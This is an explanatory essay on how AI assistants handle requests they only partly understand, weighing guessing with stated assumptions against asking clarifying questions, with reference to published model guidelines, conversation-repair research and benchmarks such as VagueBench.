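# How an AI assistant should act when it only half understands a request

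## What it means to half understand a request

People write and speak to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude much as they would to another person. They leave out whatever seems obvious, mistype, use words that could mean two things, or switch into a language the assistant handles badly. The assistant may then have a good idea of most of what the user wants but be unsure of the rest. Developers and researchers disagree about what it should do in that case.

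In *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells a voice assistant to send a package to fifteen Oak Street. Noise covers the number, and the assistant hears "fifty". If it guesses, the package goes to the wrong house. If it asks for the number again, it probably gets the address right, but the user has to take one more turn. It could also say what it did not understand ("I have Oak Street, but the number wasn't clear") and let the user decide what to do next. Or it could decline to place the order. Researchers use the term "clarifying question" for a question whose answer would narrow down what the user wants, and they often call declining "abstention".

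An assistant can combine these responses. It can guess and say so, as in "I'm sending it to 50 Oak Street, tell me if that's wrong," which gives the user a chance to correct the guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic for a user, sorts responses to vague requests by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of having noticed the vagueness. An assistant can also answer several interpretations at once. That saves a round of questions, but *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that such answers tend to be wordy and that the interpretations sometimes contradict each other. Admitting to not understanding can also serve as a question, as in this example from *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a study of speech recognition errors: "I didn't catch what you said between 'Yeah' and 'the like'."

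The overlap makes published figures hard to compare. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back from questions they cannot properly answer, counts a clarifying question as an abstention when the request is unclear. It also counts an answer that covers several perspectives, so an assistant that almost never declines a request could still score high.

### Where understanding breaks down

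The most familiar source of trouble is ambiguity, where a request could mean more than one thing. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the series The Office end?", which could refer to the British series or the American one. Often one meaning is far likelier than the others. A user who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill usually means the American bill, though Canada and Australia have one too. Ambiguity does more harm when the request is for an action. OpenAI (2025), in its published rules for its models, warns of an assistant that takes "clean up my desktop" as an order to delete the files.

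When information is missing, the goal is clear but the request leaves out something needed to reach it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. The assistant has to name an animal and knows only that it can swim, so the animal could be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. No word in the request has two meanings. A question about gills would separate the shark from the rest, but telling all four apart takes three facts: whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers.

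Models tend to underestimate how much information is missing. Huang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on logic problems with two facts missing, and the models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. A lucky guess can also hide the gap from anyone checking the answer. On one medical test, a mid-sized model answered 60 to 70 per cent of cases correctly from the incomplete description alone.

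*LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks to see how agents cope, distinguishes ambiguity from missing information by their consequences. Each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different but possibly complete result, whereas a request missing critical information can't be completed until someone supplies it. Researchers call missing information underspecification, though many use that word for ambiguity as well. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses it for both, and its title shows why the two are hard to separate. "Championship" could mean the second tier of English football or some other competition, and one could describe the problem equally well as a word with several meanings or as a detail the user left out.

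Sometimes the user makes a complete request, but the assistant receives it with parts missing or wrong. This happens most obviously with speech. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, treats misheard letters, numbers, names and codes as common errors that an agent should expect. Ivry and colleagues add two less obvious failures, in which the assistant mistakes a bystander's "fifty" for the user's own words, or acts on "fifty" before the user gets to "sorry, fifteen". Typing errors can also change a request, as when one wrong letter turns "do not send it" into "do now send it". In a photographed receipt, a 3 might be an 8.

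The remaining source is a weak language, one in which the model performs poorly, usually because it saw little text in that language during training. Researchers call such languages low-resource. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows the small open model Qwen3-4B working on an arithmetic problem that is clear to anyone who reads Swahili. The model wrote "This is confusing" in its reasoning, then dropped the condition that one of the oranges was bad and reached a wrong answer.

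If a request is ambiguous or missing information, the problem is in the request itself, and a careful human reader would be stuck too. A damaged signal is a problem with the channel, and poor knowledge of the language is a limit of the model. The source of the problem affects which remedy can work. If the user meant the British series, they can say so in one word. If noise covered a number, repeating it helps once the noise has stopped. But if the model understands Swahili poorly and asks a clarifying question in it, the reply will also be in Swahili, and the model may misread that too.

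Ambiguity in a request is hard to separate from gaps in the model's knowledge, however. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only one of the films has no reason to ask which one the user means, so its ignorance can look like confidence about the user's meaning. They therefore count both the correct answers that a question admits and the smaller set that a given model knows and can produce. On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, larger and more capable models reached more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

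*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) instead divides ambiguity into five kinds, depending on whether it lies in the wording, the user's intent, the context, the knowledge that user and model share, or the conversation itself. The last kind covers users who answer a clarifying question vaguely or contradict what they said before, so that asking doesn't help the assistant understand the request.

### Not understanding and not knowing

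An assistant can also understand a question completely but lack the answer. "Who was deputy mayor of this town in 1954?" has one reading, and most models will be unable to answer it. Nahum and colleagues note that the two failures call for different remedies. An assistant might ask the user or hold back when a question is ambiguous, and hedge or look the matter up when it lacks the answer. Asking the user would be pointless in the second case, since the user does not know either.

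Uncertainty can have a third, harmless cause, which is that a question has many right answers. A model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert may give a different correct answer on every attempt. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Why Don't You Know?* to argue that a single uncertainty score mixes causes that need different handling.

Experiments show a difference between not understanding a question and not knowing how to answer it. On a set of easy mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B solved 29.3 per cent in Swahili and 96.5 per cent in English. When Kang and colleagues placed a correct English translation at the start of the model's reasoning, it solved 88.0 per cent of the Swahili problems, so most of its failures had come from misreading the problems rather than from weak mathematics. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*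 (2025) sorts uncertain cases by likely cause, clarifies the question, and measures how far the model's uncertainty falls. It fell most where the cause was ambiguity and least where the model lacked knowledge, as one would expect if the two are separate problems.

### How people handle it

People often half understand each other, and psychologists and linguists have studied what they do about it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the joint work by which speakers establish that one has understood the other. They write that a listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice without hearing the words correctly, may hear the words without grasping what the speaker meant, or may understand. These states can apply to parts of a sentence. In one of their recorded conversations, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies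 "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". She had understood the beginning of the question but was unsure of the last few words, so she checked those.

People try to understand each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", not perfectly, and the criterion depends on the purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, but people don't repeat gossip back this way. Clark and Brennan also argue that people minimise the combined work of both partners, so how they check understanding depends on the medium. A quick check takes almost no effort face to face. Handing over the turn takes more effort in typed exchanges, so people try to get more done before they do it.

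When grounding fails, the listener can ask for what linguists call repair. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in twelve languages, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. It found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble, about one every 1.4 minutes. Three forms made up the great majority in every language: questions like "Huh?", which leave the problem unspecified; questions like "Who?", which identify the unclear part; and questions like "She had a boy?", which offer a guess for the speaker to confirm.

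Listeners preferred the most specific request for clarification they could manage. This is slightly surprising, because "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort and leaves the speaker to repeat everything. A specific request shifts work from the speaker to the listener, and the total is small, since request and repair together took about as long as the single turn they fixed. The estimated probability that a listener used an open request such as "Huh?" was 39 per cent in untroubled conditions and 78 per cent when there was noise during the turn, presumably because someone who caught very little has nothing specific to ask about. *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?* lists thirty-one languages with an interjection of roughly the same form.

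Human practice does not settle what an assistant should do. The most specific of these forms, "She had a boy?", both guesses at the meaning and asks whether the guess is right. The conversations were also between family and friends, who were there to reply. Written exchanges go less smoothly, and *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people on the site often start a repair that nobody completes. Designers of speech systems have begun to copy the most specific form, with mixed success.

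### Confidence in the reading

A person who says "Who?" knows which part is missing. For an assistant to do the same, something in it has to track how likely it is to have understood. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, put the relation between understanding and answering in a formula:

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q), summed over all readings d

Here q is the question, a is an answer, and d is one reading of the question. P(d | q) is the probability that the user meant d, and P(a | d) is the probability of the answer given that reading. A model's confidence that it has understood the request is its confidence in the reading, which is distinct from the probability that the answer is right.

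The distinction helps a model decide whether to ask the user a question or search for the answer. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure the user means the American version of The Office and 95 per cent sure when that version ended. Because the British version ended in a different year, the chance that the model's date is the one the user wanted is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. Now suppose that for the question about the deputy mayor, the model is 95 per cent sure of the reading and 80 per cent sure of the name. The combined probability is again 76 per cent, but asking the user would remove most of the doubt in the first case, and searching would remove most of it in the second.

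Uncertainty about what a request means does not always affect the answer. Nahum and colleagues observe that "What is the tallest building in the world?" can refer to the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, and that both interpretations may lead to the same building.

Such numbers are only useful if they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. Suppose an assistant is 70 per cent confident in its reading of each of 100 requests. It is calibrated at that level if it understood 70 of them. If it understood only 50, it is overconfident and will guess when it should have checked. If it understood 90, it is underconfident and will tend to ask about requests that were clear enough to answer. But a calibrated assistant may still be unable to tell which requests it misread. One that says "70 per cent" every time and understands 70 per cent of requests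 is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same whether or not it understood. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates the requests an assistant understood from those it misread.

### Four views and what divides them

One view is that the assistant should normally take the most likely reading, do the work and say what it assumed. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, partly supports this. It tells the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", so a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well get several. But it also tells the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

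Others think the assistant should ask first, because a single confident answer hides a choice that was the user's to make. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but rarely ask about it unprompted. It recommends training that rewards asking.

A third group makes the choice depend on the stakes. *EVA-Bench* requires a voice agent to clear up doubts before it changes a record or does something irreversible, but not before a simple look-up. OpenAI likewise wants its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent.

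The last view is that an assistant that understands too little of a request should not answer or act until it understands enough. Its supporters are thinking of cases where a guess would be unreliable and a clarifying question might not work any better.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a wrong guess does compared with an unnecessary question, and who bears that harm. People also disagree about how well models can detect that they have not understood a request, and whether training can improve this. Every policy except always asking or always guessing depends on that ability. Detecting the problem may not be enough, since *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) found that models had trouble picking the right question to ask even on problems they could solve once given the missing fact. It is also unclear how far results from clean English text apply to languages that models handle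 less well, bad telephone lines and blurred photographs.

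## The case for guessing and saying what was assumed

Almost any request can be read in more than one way, but few leave a sensible reader in real doubt. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe may not say how many people are eating, or whether they want thin French pancakes or thick American ones. A friend who cooks would give them a recipe anyway and mention that it makes eight thick pancakes. People who favour guessing want assistants to do the same.

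One argument for guessing is that it saves most people a reply. Suppose 100 people ask for popular colleges in Rochester, and 90 mean the city in New York while 10 mean the one in Minnesota. If the assistant asks which city they mean, all 100 have to reply before they get a list. If it answers for New York and says so, 90 get what they wanted, and the other 10 write "Minnesota", as they would have had to if asked. Those 10 lose only the time it takes to wait for the wrong list and glance at it.

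Guessing requires fewer replies than asking because only the users the assistant misread have to correct it, while everyone has to answer a question. This holds even when the likeliest reading is barely ahead of the others. Asking can still be better if a wrong guess causes the user enough extra trouble. In the Rochester case, a wrong guess would have to be ten times as much trouble as a question before asking everyone became the better policy. With three equally likely readings, it would have to be only one and a half times as much trouble.

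A question can also burden the user with more than writing a short reply. They may have stepped away while the assistant worked, and come back to a question instead of a result. They may not know the answer yet. Someone who wants a logo "in a modern style" may struggle to say what modern means to them but can tell at once that a particular draft is wrong. Clark and Brennan pointed out that handing over the turn in typed exchanges also takes effort. People who face too many questions may stop reading them. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything.

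### How OpenAI draws the line

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025 the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In October 2025 the heading put "Consider uncertainty" before both. OpenAI first mentioned only questions and later put assumptions ahead of them, though a heading is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

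Under the October 2025 heading, OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. Before asking, it should try to fill the gap from the context, the user's files or a web search. OpenAI considers trivial questions a waste of the user's time and suggests stating an assumption instead. The assistant should typically "take a stab" at the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless the consequences of a mistake would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt. It can also ask a question and start work at the same time, so the user isn't left waiting.

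This guideline has the lowest level of authority in the Spec, so users and developers can override it implicitly. If a user has already complained twice about wrong guesses, the assistant has a good reason to ask.

To guess what a user wants, the assistant needs some idea of who is asking. OpenAI tells it to assume that users generally want what "an average, reasonable human being" would want, and therefore to avoid unnecessary questions. This assumption matters most when the user makes no request. People paste in only an error message, presumably wanting an explanation, or code with its failed tests, presumably wanting a fix. Asking them what they want would seem obtuse. Anything the user or developer has said or implied overrides the assumption.

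OpenAI illustrates the guideline with four examples. In one, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, name the state, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to ask "New York or Minnesota?" first. It doesn't explain why, but the likely reasons are that the New York city is larger and better known for its colleges, a wrong list does little harm, and someone who meant Minnesota will see the problem in the first line.

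OpenAI wants a different response to a similar request, "Who's on the roster of the giants?" The user could mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri baseball team in Japan. The assistant should ask which one or give a comprehensive answer. It should not simply give the San Francisco roster unless it remembers that the user is a fan of that team. The stakes are about as low as in the Rochester case, so the difference probably depends on how much more likely one reading is than the others. But the reply that OpenAI rejects names the team, so a user who wanted New York would notice the mistake immediately. Someone who strongly favors guessing might accept that reply if it ended by inviting the user to correct it.

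In the Valentine's card example, the user clearly wants help writing a card to their husband, but the assistant knows nothing about him and can't look him up. OpenAI wants it to ask about the tone and any special memories, and rejects a card full of sentiments that would suit any husband. This example fits the general default less well than the others do. A bad draft takes a few seconds to read, and it might help the user realise that they wanted something funny. However, the rejected reply offers a draft without asking for anything that would improve it. OpenAI allows any combination of guessing and asking, so four lines of verse followed by a request for a memory or two would seem to be within the guideline.

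In the last example, a developer wants some Python code translated into JavaScript, with only valid code in return. JavaScript can run in a browser or on a server, and the right translation depends on which. The assistant should not ask, because some developers pass a model's output straight to another program. A question in English could break that program and reach nobody who could answer it. The code also opens a file by its path, which a web page can't normally do, so a server is much more likely. The assistant therefore writes for Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript outside a browser, and says so in a comment at the top, which a programmer can read and which doesn't affect how the code runs.

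The assistant guesses when the context favours one reading and a mistake is easy to fix, or when nobody is available to answer a question. It asks when several readings are about equally likely, or when it needs material that only the user has. Sometimes careful wording makes both unnecessary. If a user wants to know what to ask their nurse before a procedure, OpenAI prefers "your nurse" to "her", which avoids assuming the nurse's gender.

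### The 2026 documents

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions have to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. The new Spec has five core values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI regards the first, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation. She also reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. A new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

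Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. On his account, the model should cover all the possibilities of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. That sounds closer to the Giants example than to the Rochester one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. The Rochester and Giants examples are more useful by that standard, because the two requests look alike but need different responses.

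In the new text, OpenAI also objects to a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because the model then substitutes its own judgement for theirs. It adds that a prediction of what the user might eventually decide is not a decision the user has made. An assistant that says which Rochester it chose has not decided privately, and the user is still free to choose another, so the objection need not apply to guesses that are stated openly.

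Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on judgement than on rules. It has Claude look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and ask about genuine ambiguity. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough, in most cases, to work out for itself any rules the company might have written. Mowshowitz sees the same contrast between the two companies and thinks the new Spec may have widened it.

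Whether an assistant should guess or ask depends largely on what counts as genuine ambiguity. Several places are called Rochester, but the name is much less ambiguous in a conversation about applying to colleges in New York. If Claude asked whenever a request had two possible meanings, it would have to ask about nearly everything. An assistant can also guess wrong by reading too much into a request. Someone who wants a smoother opening paragraph probably doesn't want a new argument in it, even if the old one needs replacing.

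### Advice to developers and what users prefer

Developers can reduce guessing by writing better instructions. Microsoft advises developers who use GPT 5.1 to give clearer instructions the more strictly a task needs to run, and to spell out the steps where the model has to follow a fixed business process or format. Where the goal matters more than the exact form, the model can adapt its plan and output to the request. The developer thus rules out the guesses they couldn't tolerate and leaves the rest to the model. This is harder for ordinary users, who often don't know which details the model will have to guess.

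Guessing also becomes more attractive as models get better at working out what people mean. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, as delivering what users asked for "with less back and forth". If a model reads 98 of 100 requests correctly, asking a question every time is worthwhile only if a wrong guess is more than fifty times as bad as a question. For an older model that reads 90 correctly, the threshold is ten times. But less back and forth is a good sign only if the answers were right, since users who haven't noticed a wrong assumption don't write back either.

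In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking can also show a plan of its thinking before it answers, and the user can redirect it while it works. If the plan includes the model's assumptions, the user can spot a wrong one before the model has done much work based on it. This is a compromise between guessing and asking, because the model doesn't have to wait for a reply, but a user who is watching can still step in early.

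Users seem to value speed. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a response at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. A clarifying question also delays the answer, and the user has to reply to it. But OpenAI's observation was about waiting, and people may mind a relevant question less than silence. The friends and relatives whom Dingemanse and colleagues recorded often asked each other to repeat or clarify something and carried on talking. A preference for speed supports guessing on easy requests, but it is much weaker evidence for guessing on requests that the assistant would often get wrong, since a fast wrong answer still has to be corrected.

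According to the release notes, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to use fewer teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…". An invitation to correct an assumption can look much like one of these phrases, and someone who has learned to skip the last line of every reply will probably skip the invitation too.

### When the user misses the assumption

The main objection to guessing is that people may not notice when the assistant has guessed wrong, especially if it doesn't mention the guess. A user who asks when The Office ended and reads "2013" can't tell that the assistant assumed they meant the American series. If they meant the British one, they leave with the wrong date and no reason to doubt it. Suppose the assistant misreads 10 users in 100 and 4 of them never find out. Guessing saves 90 people from having to answer a clarifying question but misinforms 4, and whether that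 is worthwhile depends on what the 4 do with the answer.

The simplest remedy is to put the assumption inside the answer. "The American series ended in 2013" is only a few words longer, and the user reads the assumption before the date. An invitation at the end is easier to miss. The Rochester answer names New York in its opening words and also mentions other Rochesters at the end.

An assistant may also make an assumption without recognizing it, like the model that has information about only one of the Jungle Book films. It can't state that assumption or ask about it, so this is no reason to prefer asking. Guessing may even work better here, because a model that habitually gives specific answers will name the 1967 film along with the actor, and a user who meant the 2016 film can then spot the mismatch.

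That defence is weaker for long tasks. An agent that builds a budget spreadsheet might make dozens of assumptions about dates, currencies and categories, and few people would read a list of them all. It could mention only the ones that would change the totals, but then it would have to judge which ones those are. The comment at the top of the translated code is also a weak safeguard, because it helps only someone who opens the file.

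An assistant that uses memory can also make assumptions the user doesn't see. Mowshowitz summarises the October 2026 guidance as telling the model to use what it knows about a user "silently or naturally" when possible. This makes conversation smoother and usually does no harm. If the San Francisco fan is asking about the New York Giants for once, they will notice the mistake from the players' names. They would be less likely to notice if the assistant had used an old address to work out which local tax applied.

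An assistant that assumes an average user also makes more mistakes for some people than for others. If it always guesses New York, people in Minnesota always have to correct it, and some of them will be in the minority on the next request too. OpenAI's instruction to use context helps these users only after the assistant has learned something about them.

All these replies work best when the user sees the answer before anything depends on it. If the assistant has already sent an email or deleted a folder, stating the assumption only helps the user see what went wrong. OpenAI makes an exception for some of these cases. When a user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", it wants the assistant to lean towards checking with them before doing anything that could cause problems.

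## The case for asking first

Guessing works well when a request has a few likely readings and one of them suits most people, but users often leave out too much for that. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who types only "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at around $120 a head, preferably with a private room. An assistant that guesses will probably list popular Japanese restaurants in the city. Even a very capable assistant can't work out the other details from four words, but it could learn a good deal by asking one question about the occasion.

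Zhang and colleagues attribute such omissions to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining that someone else doesn't know what you know. People leave details out even when they have them in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people received complete instructions and had to pass them on to a model through a chat window. They passed on everything only 34 per cent of the time.

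Guessing also works less well when a request leaves out several details. In the Rochester example, it saved 90 people in 100 from having to reply. But if a request leaves out four details, and the assistant has a 70 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly, independently of the others, all four guesses will be right for only 24 people in 100. The other 76 have to write back anyway, after reading the answer and working out what is wrong with it, so asking everyone first adds only 24 replies.

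Some of the 76 won't write back, because they can't tell that the list of restaurants ignores private rooms. They may book an unsuitable restaurant or decide that the assistant isn't much use. By asking first, the assistant makes them aware of the choice before either happens.

### Real requests with the details removed

Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. They don't explain how they decided what was critical, so the figure is only a rough guide. For a more controlled test of how often models ask about missing information, they built VagueBench, which removes known parts of complete requests.

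The dataset started as more than 100,000 queries from users who had agreed to research use. Filtering discarded 95 per cent of them, including unsafe queries, greetings, queries that depended on an earlier message, and queries without enough detail for some of it to be removed. The 4,930 remaining queries averaged 1.4 goals and 4.6 details.

A language model then degraded each query. It first weakened or removed the words that show what the user wants done. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points, with a focus on its economic implications, became "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". This kept 77 per cent of the original information on average. The model next removed most of the details as well, which left a phrase such as "Help me work on this article" and about 19 per cent of the information.

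Another language model plays the user. It has the complete request but reveals a hidden detail only when the assistant asks about it. If the assistant asks about price, the simulated user answers "around $120 per person". A question that covers two details gets both. If the assistant asks about something that isn't in the request, it gets a reply such as "you decide for me". The conversation ends when the assistant answers the request, when no details are left to reveal, or after ten turns.

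Zhang and colleagues measure three things. The first is the ask rate, the share of requests the assistant answers with a question. The second is how many hidden pieces of information it recovers per turn once it starts asking. The third, coverage, scores the final answer against the complete request from 0 to 1. An answer loses marks for leaving out something the user wanted and for assuming something the user never said.

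They tested seven models on 250 requests in both vague versions, with no instruction except "You are a helpful assistant." The ask rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Goal obscured, details kept | Goal obscured, most details removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 1.2 |
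| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Larger models did not consistently ask more than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to answer directly, and that they could ask more if encouraged. In support of this, a short instruction saying that the model may ask when necessary raised Qwen3.5-27B's ask rate to 38.4 per cent on the first kind of request and 47.2 per cent on the second.

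The extra questions raised coverage on the vaguest requests from 0.38 to 0.50. On complete requests the same instruction barely changed coverage (0.58 to 0.59), so most of the gain on vague ones probably came from what the users revealed. The model also asked questions on 42.8 per cent of the complete requests, which needed none. But training can make a model more selective, since Zhang and colleagues later trained the same one to ask questions on roughly nine in ten vague requests and only one in twenty complete ones.

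### What the ask rates measure

VagueBench treats every vague request as one the assistant should ask about. If the assistant answers and adds an optional question at the end, the response counts as an answer, and the conversation stops there. OpenAI's preferred reply about colleges in Rochester would therefore count as a failure to ask, and the user would have no chance to write "Minnesota". Someone who favours guessing can fairly object that the test leaves out the step that makes a wrong guess easy to correct. Coverage is a fairer measure, because a good answer scores well whether or not the assistant asked anything.

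Zhang and colleagues defend their labels with a human check. Two graduate students looked at 50 requests of each kind and decided whether the missing information called for a question. They chose to ask on 98 and 96 per cent of the requests that kept their details, and on all of the others. Qwen3.5-27B had asked on roughly 2 per cent. But the students saw the complete request beside the vague one, so they already knew what was missing. A model sees only the vague version, as a human assistant would. The students also didn't have to wait for a reply.

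Some of the requests hardly seem to need a question. Anyone asked to "work on" an article, with five bullet points on its economic implications, would probably write a summary, which is what the user wanted. Asking therefore helped little on such requests, and the instruction to ask when necessary raised Qwen3.5-27B's coverage only from 0.49 to 0.52. The case for asking is much stronger for "Help me work on this article", which could mean translating it, shortening it or correcting the grammar.

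A missing detail may also be one that the assistant would have assumed correctly. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), eight people checked a similar test, in which a user reveals a task one detail at a time, and found that some of the details listed as required only confirmed a default. Asking about those would waste the user's time.

One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples shows how asking can go wrong. A user wants help with short-term stocks for the following Monday. In three turns, the model the researchers had trained to ask questions learns that the user wants recommendations, doesn't mind risk and is a private investor. It then suggests leading companies in popular sectors and a limit on losses, and explains that it can't name any stocks, which it could have said before asking its first question.

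### When the first answer gets in the way

People who favour guessing assume that a user can correct a wrong guess in a word or two. Laban and colleagues tested something close to this. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. One conversation starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user reveals at most one piece per message, and the model can respond in any way.

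All 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. The average drop was 39 per cent. When the models got the same pieces together in one message, they scored 95 per cent as well as they had with the original wording, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Most of it came from unreliability. Scores typically differed by 50 points out of 100 between the best and worst runs of the same instruction.

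The models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept parts of that answer after the user had supplied the facts. On the code and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison may overstate the benefit of waiting, since the models may have waited on problems where it was obvious that something was missing.

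Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that early answers make later ones worse. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every piece of the instruction in a single message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when given the same pieces without the earlier conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation, most likely its own attempts, was still lowering its score. A user who corrects one wrong assumption may therefore get an answer that still contains others.

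These results also weaken the case for asking. A clarifying question spreads a request over at least two messages, and the two models that Laban and colleagues tested with split instructions became much less reliable once an instruction came in two parts. Even the conversations in which models waited longest before first attempting an answer scored well below the average of about 80 that the models reached on those tasks with full instructions.

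An assistant might avoid the problem by collecting the user's answers, writing out the complete request and starting again from there. Laban and colleagues advise users to do something similar themselves. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which a second model turns the user's messages into explicit instructions before they reach the assistant. This recovered much of the lost performance, but the second model relies on patterns in past conversations, so the system is partly a better way of guessing.

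The average drop in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 per cent when Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of these models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that further training can largely close the gap in small models. If models learn to abandon their wrong assumptions, early guesses will do less damage and this argument for asking will weaken.

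### When people don't know what to mention

A user can correct an assumption only if they know it matters. Doctors interview patients for this reason. Someone with a severe headache may not think to mention that it came on within seconds, which a doctor would want to know.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

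When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was worse than the control group. Omitted symptoms explain only part of this gap, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of their conversations with participants. So about 26 percentage points of the gap arose because the model never suggested a relevant condition, and at least another 34 because participants left the suggestion out of their final answer. Better questions could reduce the first part of the gap but would do little about the second.

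Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Participants also had a complete written description to consult, which a sick person at home doesn't have. But Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and didn't test a model told to interview the user. They show that people leave out important symptoms, but not how many of those symptoms a good series of questions would bring out.

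### When the user's reply doesn't help

When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a simulated patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did. Its results also did not predict which situations people would find difficult. This is a reason to be careful with VagueBench, whose simulated user has an exact goal and states it when asked. Real users may misunderstand the question or lose patience. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study seems to have deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results are probably an upper bound.

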